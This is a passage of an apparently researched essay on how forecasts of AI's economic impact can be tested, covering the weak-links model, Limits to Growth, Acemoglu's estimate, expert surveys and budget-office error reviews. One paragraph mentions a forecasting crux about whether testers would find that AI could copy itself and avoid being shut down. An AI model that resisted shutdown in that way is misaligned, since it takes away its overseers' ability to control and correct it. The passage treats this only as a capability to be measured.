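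The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Friedman in "Why Look Under the Hood?" (1992) with the example of a used car. A road test shows how the car runs today, but a sensible buyer also has a mechanic look at the engine to learn how it will run later and in other conditions. Hausman's point is especially strong for long-run forecasts. Nobody can fully check a forecast for 2060 before then, so until 2060 much of the evidence comes from examining its assumptions. Friedman's standard also allows some earlier tests, since he counted predictions about past events that nobody had yet examined.

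Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify, or prove true, a model of a natural system. Natural systems are open, so something outside the model can always affect the result, and different models can produce the same result. If a model predicts 2 percent growth and growth is 2 percent, it is a fallacy to conclude that the model is true, because a false model could have made the same prediction. Agreement with the data can only partially confirm a model, and modelers can judge it only relative to other models. The same limits apply to economies, which are open to wars, pandemics and new inventions.

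Oreskes and her coauthors also say that validation is impossible, but by validation they mean something more demanding than testing a forecast against outcomes. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that modelers used the word in contradictory ways, with some calling validation essential and others impossible. He proposed that validating a model means showing it is good enough for a stated purpose. Under this definition, a growth model could be valid for a five-year budget but not for a forecast to 2100.

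### Rival models that agree for decades

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives a clear example of models that we can't yet tell apart with data. In the paper's model, the economy has to complete many tasks, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Machines improve much faster than people, so growth comes mainly from moving tasks from people to machines. As production gets cheaper, the economy can also fund more research, which improves the machines further. But the tasks still done by people limit total output.

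The two economists fitted the model to US business data since 1950 and then gave it three different endings:

| What happens to the remaining human tasks | Growth over the next 75 years | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|
| Machines never take over the last 3 percent | Rises slowly | Falls toward 0.5 percent a year |
| The human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Rises slowly | Keeps rising, toward 19 percent a year |
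| Machines take over every task | Rises slowly | Explodes |

Jones and Tonetti call the three growth paths "indistinguishable" for those 75 years. In all three, income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. An economist in 2060 with perfect GDP data could confirm the model's forecast and still not know whether growth would later explode or nearly stop. In a slide from *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom likewise calls explosive growth and weak links difficult to distinguish "for many years".

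Data can show sooner how fast machines are improving. In the version based on the whole business sector, machine productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Jones and Tonetti also ran a version in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth in this version starts at 4.2 percent a year instead of 2, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Given the postwar variation in GDP per person, a 2.2-point difference in growth takes about five years to reach two standard errors, and in this version the difference keeps widening.

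US nonfarm business output grew by 2.5 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, so the economy has not switched to the fast path yet. Supporters can reply that the switch is still to come, but this is another appeal to delay, and it can't be tested without a starting year. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that Jones's fastest scenario now has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, and itself forecasts at least 30 percent. GDP data from the 2030s should easily distinguish the two forecasts.

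Researchers could find differences between the versions earlier by tracking the share of tasks done by machines instead of GDP. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in the business sector by 2023. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, as in the slow version, that share will rise by about 1.6 percentage points in five years. At the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent a year, it will rise by about 3.5 points.

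Current measurements are too rough for that comparison. Jones and Tonetti obtained their automation shares by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in which years, a step they call "heroic". If the true historical rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap in productivity growth between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. A panel of firms that reported every year on the same list of tasks would provide better data.

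Looking at tasks also gives the only early evidence about the three endings. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep running kindergarten classrooms and rewiring renovated buildings for at least several decades. If a machine can rewire old buildings more cheaply than electricians by 2035, anyone who predicted that people would always do that task was wrong. If no machine can do it by then, the question stays open, because one might still do it later.

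### The Limits to Growth scenarios

Researchers have for many years compared the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* with data. A team at MIT published the study in 1972 for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with global problems. The study used a computer model, World3, to trace population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100. In most of its scenarios, growth ends in collapse during the twenty-first century. The team called its graphs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", because they showed general tendencies and not values for particular years.

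*A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner, 2008) shows that the book did not predict collapse before 2000, although critics often say it did. It also finds that data for 1970–2000 fitted the book's "standard run", a business-as-usual scenario that ends in collapse around the middle of this century. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) reaches the same result with about forty years of data. Because the scenarios show no reversal before 2000, the first thirty years could test only the growth phase. A model with the same growth and no later collapse would have fitted those years equally well.

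In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from a revised version of World3. She counted a scenario as the closest fit for a variable if it came nearest to the data and stayed within set tolerances, such as 20 percent for the variable's level. If scenarios tied, she counted each of them. Two variables had no qualifying scenario.

| Scenario | Assumptions | What follows | Closest fits |
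|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the natural resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | As above, plus exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | As above, plus new social priorities | No collapse, and welfare stays high | 3 |

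The two leading scenarios barely differ before 2020, so a count of 7 against 6 is almost no evidence about whether a collapse is coming. Herrington warns that a few more data points could change which scenario fits best. The close agreement in levels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had last been recalibrated to 1990 and Herrington scaled several of the data series to match it in that year, so those comparisons began with no error.

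Her figures on the direction of change are more informative. In the business-as-usual scenario, industrial output per person was within about 11 percent of the data, well inside the tolerance. But over the latest five-year interval, it almost stopped growing in the scenario while actual output per person kept rising. Food per person moved in the opposite direction from the data in all four scenarios, although the actual changes were small. Turning points show up first in rates of change, so anyone who compares only levels can miss when a model starts to go wrong.

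*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's parameters to fit about fifty years of data, which reduced the average error by 18 percent. In the new run, industrial output peaks at about the time of the study, and a wider collapse follows between 2024 and 2030. Some of the new parameter values are doubtful. The share of working-age people in the labor force rose from 75 percent to an impossible 102 percent, and the delay before pollution has its effects rose from 20 years to 116.

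The recalibration produces a prediction with a date, though Nebel and colleagues caution that the timing of the peak is unreliable. There is no sign of the peak so far. World manufacturing grew faster than population, by 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.7 percent in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*. Manufacturing is not quite the same as the model's industrial output, and the predicted collapse could still begin by 2030. If industry is still growing then and modelers refit World3 to put the peak in the late 2030s, there would be good reason to call the program degenerating in Lakatos's sense.

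### Severe tests

Some of these checks are stronger evidence than others. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if it were false. Galle's search for Neptune was severe, because he would almost certainly have found nothing at the predicted spot if there had been no such planet. Comparing World3 with data up to 2000 was not a severe test of the collapse, because the model would have passed even if no collapse was coming.

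The severity of a growth forecast can be estimated in advance. Suppose US productivity growth is expected to average 1.5 percent a year over the next decade without any boost from technology. If there is no boost, a forecast that growth will exceed 1.5 percent will still come true about half the time. A forecast that growth will exceed 2.5 percent will fail about 98 percent of the time if years are independent, or about 85 percent of the time with the drifting trend that Müller and Watson allow for. If growth did exceed 2.5 percent, that would be good evidence that it had really risen, though not that AI was the reason.

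A model's fit to the facts used to build it is weak evidence for the model. Jones and Tonetti knew that growth had stayed near 2 percent while computers improved enormously, and they chose parameters that fit this history. They would have chosen different parameters if these had not fit.

Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model has a prediction that could fail a severe test fairly soon. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. They calculate that if machines could do all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent, and by less than 1 percent under the assumption they prefer. In a model where cheap software can easily replace other things, the gain would be far larger. If AI makes software nearly free and GDP rises by an extra 10 percent as a result, that would count heavily against the weak-links model. Its defenders could reply that the cheap software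 had also taken over tasks in accounting or medicine, which the calculation leaves out. Both sides would therefore need to agree beforehand on which tasks count as software.

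## Testing the assumptions on which forecasters disagree

Acemoglu's forecast can't be checked in full until about 2034, but he calculated it by multiplying four numbers, and researchers can already measure some of them. Models that predict explosive growth also rest on a few assumptions, though these are harder to measure. Early checks can show which assumption two forecasters disagree on and whether it still fits the evidence, though they can't show that the overall forecast will be right, because errors may offset each other.

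### How Acemoglu arrives at 0.7 percent

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* uses Hulten's theorem to convert a cost saving in one activity into a productivity gain for the whole economy. The gain equals the percentage saving times the activity's share of all production costs. If trucking makes up 2 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.2 percent. The theorem is accurate for small changes in an economy whose markets work well.

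Acemoglu applies it to the tasks that people do at work. AI could help with 19.9 percent of them, and he expects firms to use it profitably for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. On these tasks it cuts labor costs, which are 57 percent of the total, by 27 percent:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007, or 0.7 percent

He then lowers the estimate to less than 0.55 percent. The experiments behind the 27 percent covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expects smaller savings on hard tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure.

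The next table changes one input at a time. Two of the alternative values come from Arnon, who counts 40 percent of the economy as exposed and expects savings to reach 40 percent in the coming decades. The labor share of 65 percent comes from *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic. The 46 percent figure is simply double Acemoglu's.

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Alternative | TFP gain with the alternative | TFP gain if the input were 100 percent |
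|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 19.9 percent | 40 percent | 1.4 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Share profitable to automate | 23 percent | 46 percent | 1.4 percent | 3.1 percent |
| Saving in labor costs | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.0 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Labor's share of costs | 57 percent | 65 percent | 0.8 percent | 1.2 percent |

Goldman's 2023 estimate corresponds to a TFP gain of roughly 10 percent over a decade. No single input can raise Acemoglu's result that far, even at its highest possible value. Using 40 percent for exposure, 40 percent for the saving and 65 percent for labor's share gives 10.4 percent, but only if firms use AI for every exposed task within ten years. Defending the Goldman figure with this formula therefore requires justifying several high inputs at once.

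A disagreement about one input can explain only a limited gap between forecasts. *AI Economics* attributes the whole difference between Acemoglu's result and Anthropic's to the gain per task, which it defines as the fraction of time saved. That fraction can't exceed 100 percent, so raising it could multiply Acemoglu's result by at most 3.7.

### Which of the four inputs the evidence has tested

The exposure figure of 19.9 percent builds on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. As Karger and colleagues explain, the raters counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. Acemoglu uses a saving of 27 percent, well below that threshold. If the raters were right, the saving should be at least 50 percent, and his formula gives 1.3 percent. If the experiments are more accurate, the raters were too generous and fewer tasks qualify. Since the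 ratings date from 2023, 19.9 percent is also probably too low for today's AI.

AI has saved more time on tested tasks as models have improved. In experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* found that each year of progress in leading models cut the time needed by 8 percent. If AI saves 27 percent of the time at first and the time needed then falls by 8 percent a year for ten years, the total saving reaches 68 percent. With that saving, Acemoglu's formula gives 1.8 percent.

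That calculation assumes AI will improve as much on hard tasks as on the ones researchers chose to test. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that if firms automate easy tasks first, returns should shrink as they automate harder ones. Most earlier studies of firms could not have detected this, because they recorded only whether a firm used AI or invested in it. Comparing light and heavy users would directly test Acemoglu's reason for lowering his estimate.

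The share of tasks that firms will find profitable to automate is the weakest input. Cunningham traces the 23 percent figure for this share to a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, or AI that interprets images. Nobody had a figure for language models, so this one was a rough substitute.

Data on how much people use AI provide an early check. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with 3.35 percent of US work hours in 2024, and the median economist in their survey expects 10.1 percent in 2030. AI may save only a minute of an assisted hour, so the share of hours assisted is not the share of tasks automated. But if AI cuts labor costs by 27 percent in the additional hours, it will raise TFP by about 1 percent between 2024 and 2030, which is more than Acemoglu expects by 2034. The same economists expect TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year, up from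 a recent average of 0.97 percent, and that increase would add up to roughly the same gain.

Labor's share of costs matters least, because plausible values barely change the result. Of the other three assumptions, the values for exposure and savings look too low for current models, at least on the tasks that researchers have tested. It is still uncertain how many tasks firms will find profitable to automate by 2034.

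Acemoglu's forecast could fail even if all four inputs are right, because the formula leaves out AI's effect on research. The LessWrong post *contra acemoglu on ai* calls this the biggest problem with his paper. It argues that a fairly mild change, in which more scientific fields come to rely on computing, could double productivity growth. If TFP growth doubled from about 1 percent a year to 2, the extra percentage point would be about fourteen times Acemoglu's annual figure. The post shows how much the omission could matter, but it doesn't show that research will speed up by that much.

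### What explosive-growth models assume

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's forecast with that of the economist Anton Korinek, whose simulations with Donghyun Suh reach growth of 18 percent a year if AI automates all work within twenty years. The article calls the difference 25-fold, but it compares Korinek's annual rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total. When both are measured per year, the difference is more than 200-fold.

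#### Substitution between machines and people

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when cost savings are large. The projected gain of 175 percent in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* means a worker produces 2.75 times as much in the same time, or does the same work in 64 percent less time. Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 4.6 percent if we enter the 175 percent increase in output, but 1.7 percent if we enter the 64 percent reduction in time. The right answer depends on how much more of the work firms would use once it became cheaper.

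Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms shift their mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If firms can't change the mix, the elasticity is 0 and the TFP gain in this example is 1.7 percent. The gain is 2.7 percent with an elasticity of 1 and 4.6 percent with an elasticity of 2.

When machines improve enormously, the elasticity matters far more. Suppose machines and people each do half of the work in an economy, and only the machines become more productive. Output, as a multiple of its starting level, is then:

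| Machine productivity | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times higher | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and humans do half the work, even infinitely productive machines can only double output, because the human work is what Jones calls a weak link.

#### Returns to research

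New ideas tend to get harder to find as technology advances. A simple model of this is:

growth of technology = constant × number of researchers ÷ (level of technology)^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers the economy can run rises in proportion to technology, growth speeds up when β is below 1 and slows down when β is above 1. With a β of 0.5, each doubling of technology doubles the number of researchers but cuts each one's contribution to growth by about 30 percent, so the growth rate rises by about 40 percent. With a β of 2, each researcher's contribution falls by 75 percent, so the growth rate halves.

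#### Whether AI automates research

This feedback requires AI to do essentially all of the research. If a drug project takes eight months of analysis and four months of laboratory tests, even an AI that does the analysis instantly only makes the project three times as fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes Jones's argument that such bottlenecks limit AI's effect on the production of ideas. It also cites a newer growth model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Models can already do some parts of research, so the dispute is mostly about the rest.

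#### What researchers can measure now

AI Frontiers proposes data that could test several of these assumptions. The table combines its suggestions with tests that follow from the models.

| Assumption | What researchers can measure now | What they can't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between machines and people | Whether spending on a fixed list of automated tasks rises or falls as a share of the total when they get cheaper | Whether the answer will change when people do very few tasks |
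| Returns to research | How much extra research each field has needed to keep progressing | Whether AI researchers will have the same returns as human ones |
| Automation of research | Whether results increase with computing power while the number of scientists stays the same | Whether AI can remove the last bottlenecks |
| Difficulty of tasks | Whether pay falls in easily automated jobs compared with nursing or teaching | Whether AI will ever do the hardest tasks cheaply |
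| Institutional barriers | Whether AI use is spreading in regulated industries such as health care | Whether governments will remove or add barriers later |

Spending on the cheaper tasks falls as a share of the total if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The other measures are harder to interpret. AI Frontiers suggests tracking patents per dollar of research spending, but AI also makes patents cheaper to write, so that number could rise without more discovery. Success rates in clinical trials, which it also suggests tracking, are a better measure because a drug has to work in patients. Wages are also ambiguous, because copywriters' pay could fall when companies cut their advertising, whether or not AI is replacing copywriters.

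In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that skeptics of a large effect were "winning on points", partly because Census data showed AI use below 10 percent in most sectors. That is evidence that adoption has been slow so far, but it has little bearing on models in which growth accelerates only after AI has automated much more work.

Some model predictions can be tested even though they have no date. Cunningham quotes a finding from Epoch AI's GATE model that growth may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. If AI automates 30 percent of an agreed list of tasks and growth is still 3 percent a few years later, the model will look wrong, whether that happens in 2030 or 2050.

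AI investment in 2025 was far below the level in GATE. The model calculates the level of investment that would be best for society, which for 2025 was about $25 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made capital investments of about $448 billion that year, according to an Epoch estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. Even if all of it went to AI, that is less than 2 percent of the model's figure. The model's account of how AI raises growth may still be right, but its headline growth rate depends on the much higher level of investment.

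### What experts expect if AI advances quickly

Karger and colleagues asked people how AI progress would affect the economy. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted were included, so these experts may be unusual. The economists were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting them by experience and continent had little effect on the results.

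Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

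The scenarios describe capabilities, so regulation or cost could still delay their use. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters were a little more skeptical, giving the slow scenario 45.0 percent and the rapid one 12.6 percent.

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

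| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

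Economists expect AI that outperforms people at most tasks to add about one percentage point to growth. Growth of 3.5 percent would be high for the US today, but US growth averaged 4.06 percent from 1951 to 1973. In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies take decades to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

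The median forecasts carry a lot of uncertainty. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist saw a 10 percent chance of growth below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. For AI experts, the corresponding figures were 2.3 and 9.3 percent. Even so, no group's median came near 30 percent. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to historical growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

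The researchers hope to learn whether economists or AI experts are more accurate. GDP growth to 2030 won't help much, because both groups' median forecast is 2.5 percent. It is also a weak test of the scenarios. Economists expect growth of 2.0 percent under slow progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. That 1.3-point gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of a five-year average, which is about 1.1 points given the postwar variation in GDP per person.

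Other questions in the survey should be more informative. Economists expect AI to use 2.3 percent of US electricity in 2030 if progress is slow and 7.4 percent if it is rapid. They expect people to use generative AI during 8.0 percent of work hours in the slow case and 24.2 percent in the rapid one. These quantities don't swing with recessions as GDP does, so they could show much sooner whether economists understand how AI spreads.

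### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Cunningham compared the assumptions behind fourteen published estimates and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The low estimates mostly assume AI with roughly its present abilities, while the highest assume AI that can eventually do almost everything. On this view, the growth estimates from Acemoglu and GATE would be similar if they assumed the same AI abilities.

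Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance in their economists' forecasts. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts for growth overall and under rapid progress, and worked out what the person must believe about the other two scenarios combined. They then pooled everyone's distributions. For GDP growth to 2030, the total variance divides as follows:

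| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1 percent |
| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9 percent |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3 percent |

Most of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI accounts for 16.1 percent, over fifty times as much as disagreement about AI progress. The pattern is similar for 2050 and for AI experts.

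This result depends on how large an effect people expect from rapid progress. Suppose two economists agree that rapid progress would add 1 point to growth, but one gives it a 5 percent chance and the other 25 percent. Their growth forecasts then differ by only 0.2 points. If both thought it would add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by 4 points. Most economists in the survey expect a small effect, so disagreement about the probability adds little to the variance of their forecasts.

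A made-up example in the paper's appendix shows how the result can reverse. One forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. In this example, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about its economic effects accounts for 3.1 percent.

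The analysis may also understate disagreement about AI, for two reasons. The researchers limited growth in the pooled distributions to 10 percent so that a few extreme answers would not dominate, which reduces the influence of people who expect explosive growth. The rapid scenario is also broad enough that respondents could picture different AI. If one imagined highly capable software with clumsy robots and another imagined machines that can do any job, their different growth forecasts would count as a disagreement about economics rather than about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because most respondents who departed from the scenario did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks than in robotics.

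Cunningham's method also has a weakness. Published estimates differ in many assumptions at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much each assumption matters. The tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, for example, comes mainly from different readings of the evidence on the same inputs. Both conclusions are probably right, but about different groups of forecasters. Economists who expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to growth disagree mostly about adoption, savings and other economic questions. Their disagreement with people who predict 30 percent growth depends much more on beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

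Researchers could test this now by asking both camps to forecast growth for the same precisely described AI system, including what it costs to run and which physical jobs it can do. Cunningham would be right about the source of the disagreement if Acemoglu and GATE's builders gave similar answers, but a gap as wide as 3 percent versus 25 percent would mean they disagree about economics.

A second survey already provides a little evidence. In February 2026, respondents in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who answer questions about AI every month, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents in the main survey did. Yet their economic forecasts were almost the same. We would expect this if beliefs about AI progress have little effect on these experts' growth forecasts, although the two surveys had different respondents.

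### Looking for evidence that would change minds

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also helped run the survey, tried to find questions that would bring two opposed groups closer together. The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the collapse of civilization) by 2100. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It included 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts concerned about the risk.

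Over eight weeks, participants read, argued and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates stayed so far apart, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

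Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's beliefs. Most of them had to resolve by 2030. For each candidate, participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe after learning it. In a simplified example, a skeptic puts the risk at 1 percent and a concerned expert puts it at 25 percent, and both consider a future test for dangerous AI abilities:

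| | Chance that AI shows the abilities | Estimate of risk if it does | Estimate of risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 10 percent | 5.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Concerned expert | 50 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent |

The gap between them is now 24 points. It would be 24.5 points if AI showed the abilities and 19.5 if it didn't. If the chance that it does is 30 percent, halfway between their estimates, the gap would average 21 points after the test, about an eighth smaller than it is now.

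The real cruxes were weaker. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that learning the answer would close about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 points for the median pair. Skeptics tended to want real demonstrations of harmful behavior, while the concerned group tended to focus more on research on making AI safe.

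Both groups expected powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas. Like the economists in the survey, the groups disagreed about what would happen next. In both cases, more evidence of AI progress might not be enough to resolve most of the disagreement.

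The comparison has limits. The project had only 22 participants, and it measured how much they expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. Near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, but the question was about extinction, and an economic boom is little evidence for or against that. In a dispute about growth, the same data would be direct evidence, and new figures come out every quarter.

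Economists could still use the method. Suppose one expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade and another expects 1.5. They consider whether people will use AI in more than 20 percent of work hours by 2030. The question is worth tracking if the first economist would raise the estimate to 0.5 points after a yes and the second would lower theirs to 0.8 after a no. If the first would stay at 0.1 either way, because the savings per hour might be tiny, they should measure savings per hour instead.

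## How budget offices check their own forecasts

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) regularly publish reviews of how accurate their economic forecasts were. Governments plan taxes and spending around these forecasts, so both offices have to explain their errors in public. Their reviews don't go beyond five years, but they show how routine checking works and how long a careful forecaster can keep making the same mistake.

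### How CBO scores its forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes an economic forecast every winter. It checks each one by comparing average forecast values with average outcomes over the first two years and the first five. In January 2017, for example, it forecast that GDP would grow by 2.2 percent a year over 2017 and 2018. Growth averaged 2.6 percent, so the error was −0.4 percentage points.

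In its 2023 review, CBO scored ten variables this way, using forecasts from as early as 1976. It compared itself with the Administration and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. CBO's 2025 review added another rival, the Survey of Professional Forecasters. These are some of CBO's own errors from the 2023 review, in percentage points:

| Variable | Average error, two years | RMSE, two years | Average error, five years | RMSE, five years |
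|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output growth | About 0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Growth of wages and salaries | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Interest rate on 3-month Treasury bills | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

CBO's growth forecasts have been close to unbiased, but its forecasts of wages and interest rates have been too high. The bias is larger in five-year forecasts than in two-year forecasts. CBO had already concluded in 2017 that it tends to overestimate longer-term economic trends.

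CBO's growth forecasts are slightly more accurate over five years than over two, because good and bad years partly cancel in a longer average. If each year's error were independent, an error of 1.3 points over two years would shrink to about 0.8 over five, but CBO's shrinks only to 1.1. Some of the error must persist from year to year, as it does when a forecaster has the trend wrong.

Other forecasters were about as accurate as CBO. Over five years, the root-mean-square error for growth was 1.2 percentage points for the Administration and 1.0 for the Blue Chip consensus. In 16 comparisons with the consensus, CBO was significantly more accurate once and significantly less accurate once. The forecasters usually made their large errors in the same periods, because they all missed the same recessions and changes in productivity growth, so these comparisons can't show whether any of them beat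 a simple rule.

The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the law requires CBO to assume that tax and spending laws will generally stay as they are. In early 2009, private forecasters were already allowing for a fiscal stimulus that Congress passed shortly after CBO published its forecast. Policy changes can also cause errors in budget projections. CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projection of revenues for fiscal year 2025, made before the government raised tariffs, was 6 percent too low with customs duties included and 4 percent too low without them.

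### How past errors become a range

CBO also uses its past errors to say how uncertain a new forecast is. In February 2023, its central forecast was that real GDP would grow by 1.9 percent a year over the next five years. The RMSE of its earlier five-year forecasts was 1.2 points. If errors are centered on zero and roughly follow a bell curve, about two thirds of outcomes should fall within one RMSE of the forecast. CBO therefore gave a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. (The lower end is 0.6 and not 0.7 because of rounding.)

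This method does not work for variables whose forecasts have a large bias, because the RMSE then combines bias with spread. When the average error is at least 0.3 times the RMSE, CBO instead takes the width of the range that held the middle two thirds of past errors and centers a range of that width on the forecast. For five-year forecasts of the Treasury bill rate, the width is 2.5 percentage points, so a forecast of 3 percent would get a range of 1.75 to 4.25 percent.

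CBO doesn't move the range to correct for the bias. If its forecasts of Treasury bill rates remain 1.2 points too high on average, outcomes will cluster around 1.8 percent in this example, at the bottom of the range. CBO's reason is that interest rates fell for decades, and a correction based on those years would make forecasts worse if the fall has ended. CBO also warns that its methods keep changing, which makes it hard to predict the direction of future errors from past ones.

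The range from 2023 covers growth through 2027, so CBO can check it in early 2028. CBO (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 3.7 to 6.0 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, and by 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The range is about as wide for twelve years as for two. If the errors in each year were independent, it would have narrowed from 2.3 percentage points to about 0.9. Like Müller and Watson, CBO seems to allow for a trend that may drift.

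### Differences and errors at the OBR

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the government's official forecasts, and a 2011 law requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the financial year 2024–25 and checks forecasts made about one, two and five years earlier.

CBO calls any gap between forecast and outcome an error, but the OBR calls it a "difference". The OBR keeps the word "error" for a mistake that it would have corrected before publication if it had noticed it, such as a wrong number in a spreadsheet. A gap that arises because a war raises energy prices after the forecast is a difference. The OBR also recognizes that better models, data or assumptions could have prevented some differences.

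The distinction stops critics from treating every failure to foresee a war as incompetence. But it also allows a judgment to be wrong in the same direction for fifteen years without counting as an error, because each year's forecasters believed it.

To find out where a difference in tax or spending came from, the OBR splits it into four parts: policies announced after the forecast, changes in the economy, changes in how statisticians classify items, and a remainder that reflects its own tax and spending models. Its results for 2024–25 show why the total alone isn't enough:

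| Forecast | Real GDP growth (percent) | Inflation (percent) | Government borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 central scenario | 2.0 | 2.0 | £116 billion |
| March 2023 | 2.1 | 0.6 | £85 billion |
| March 2024 | 1.2 | 1.6 | £87 billion |
| Outcome | 1.5 | 2.4 | £152 billion |

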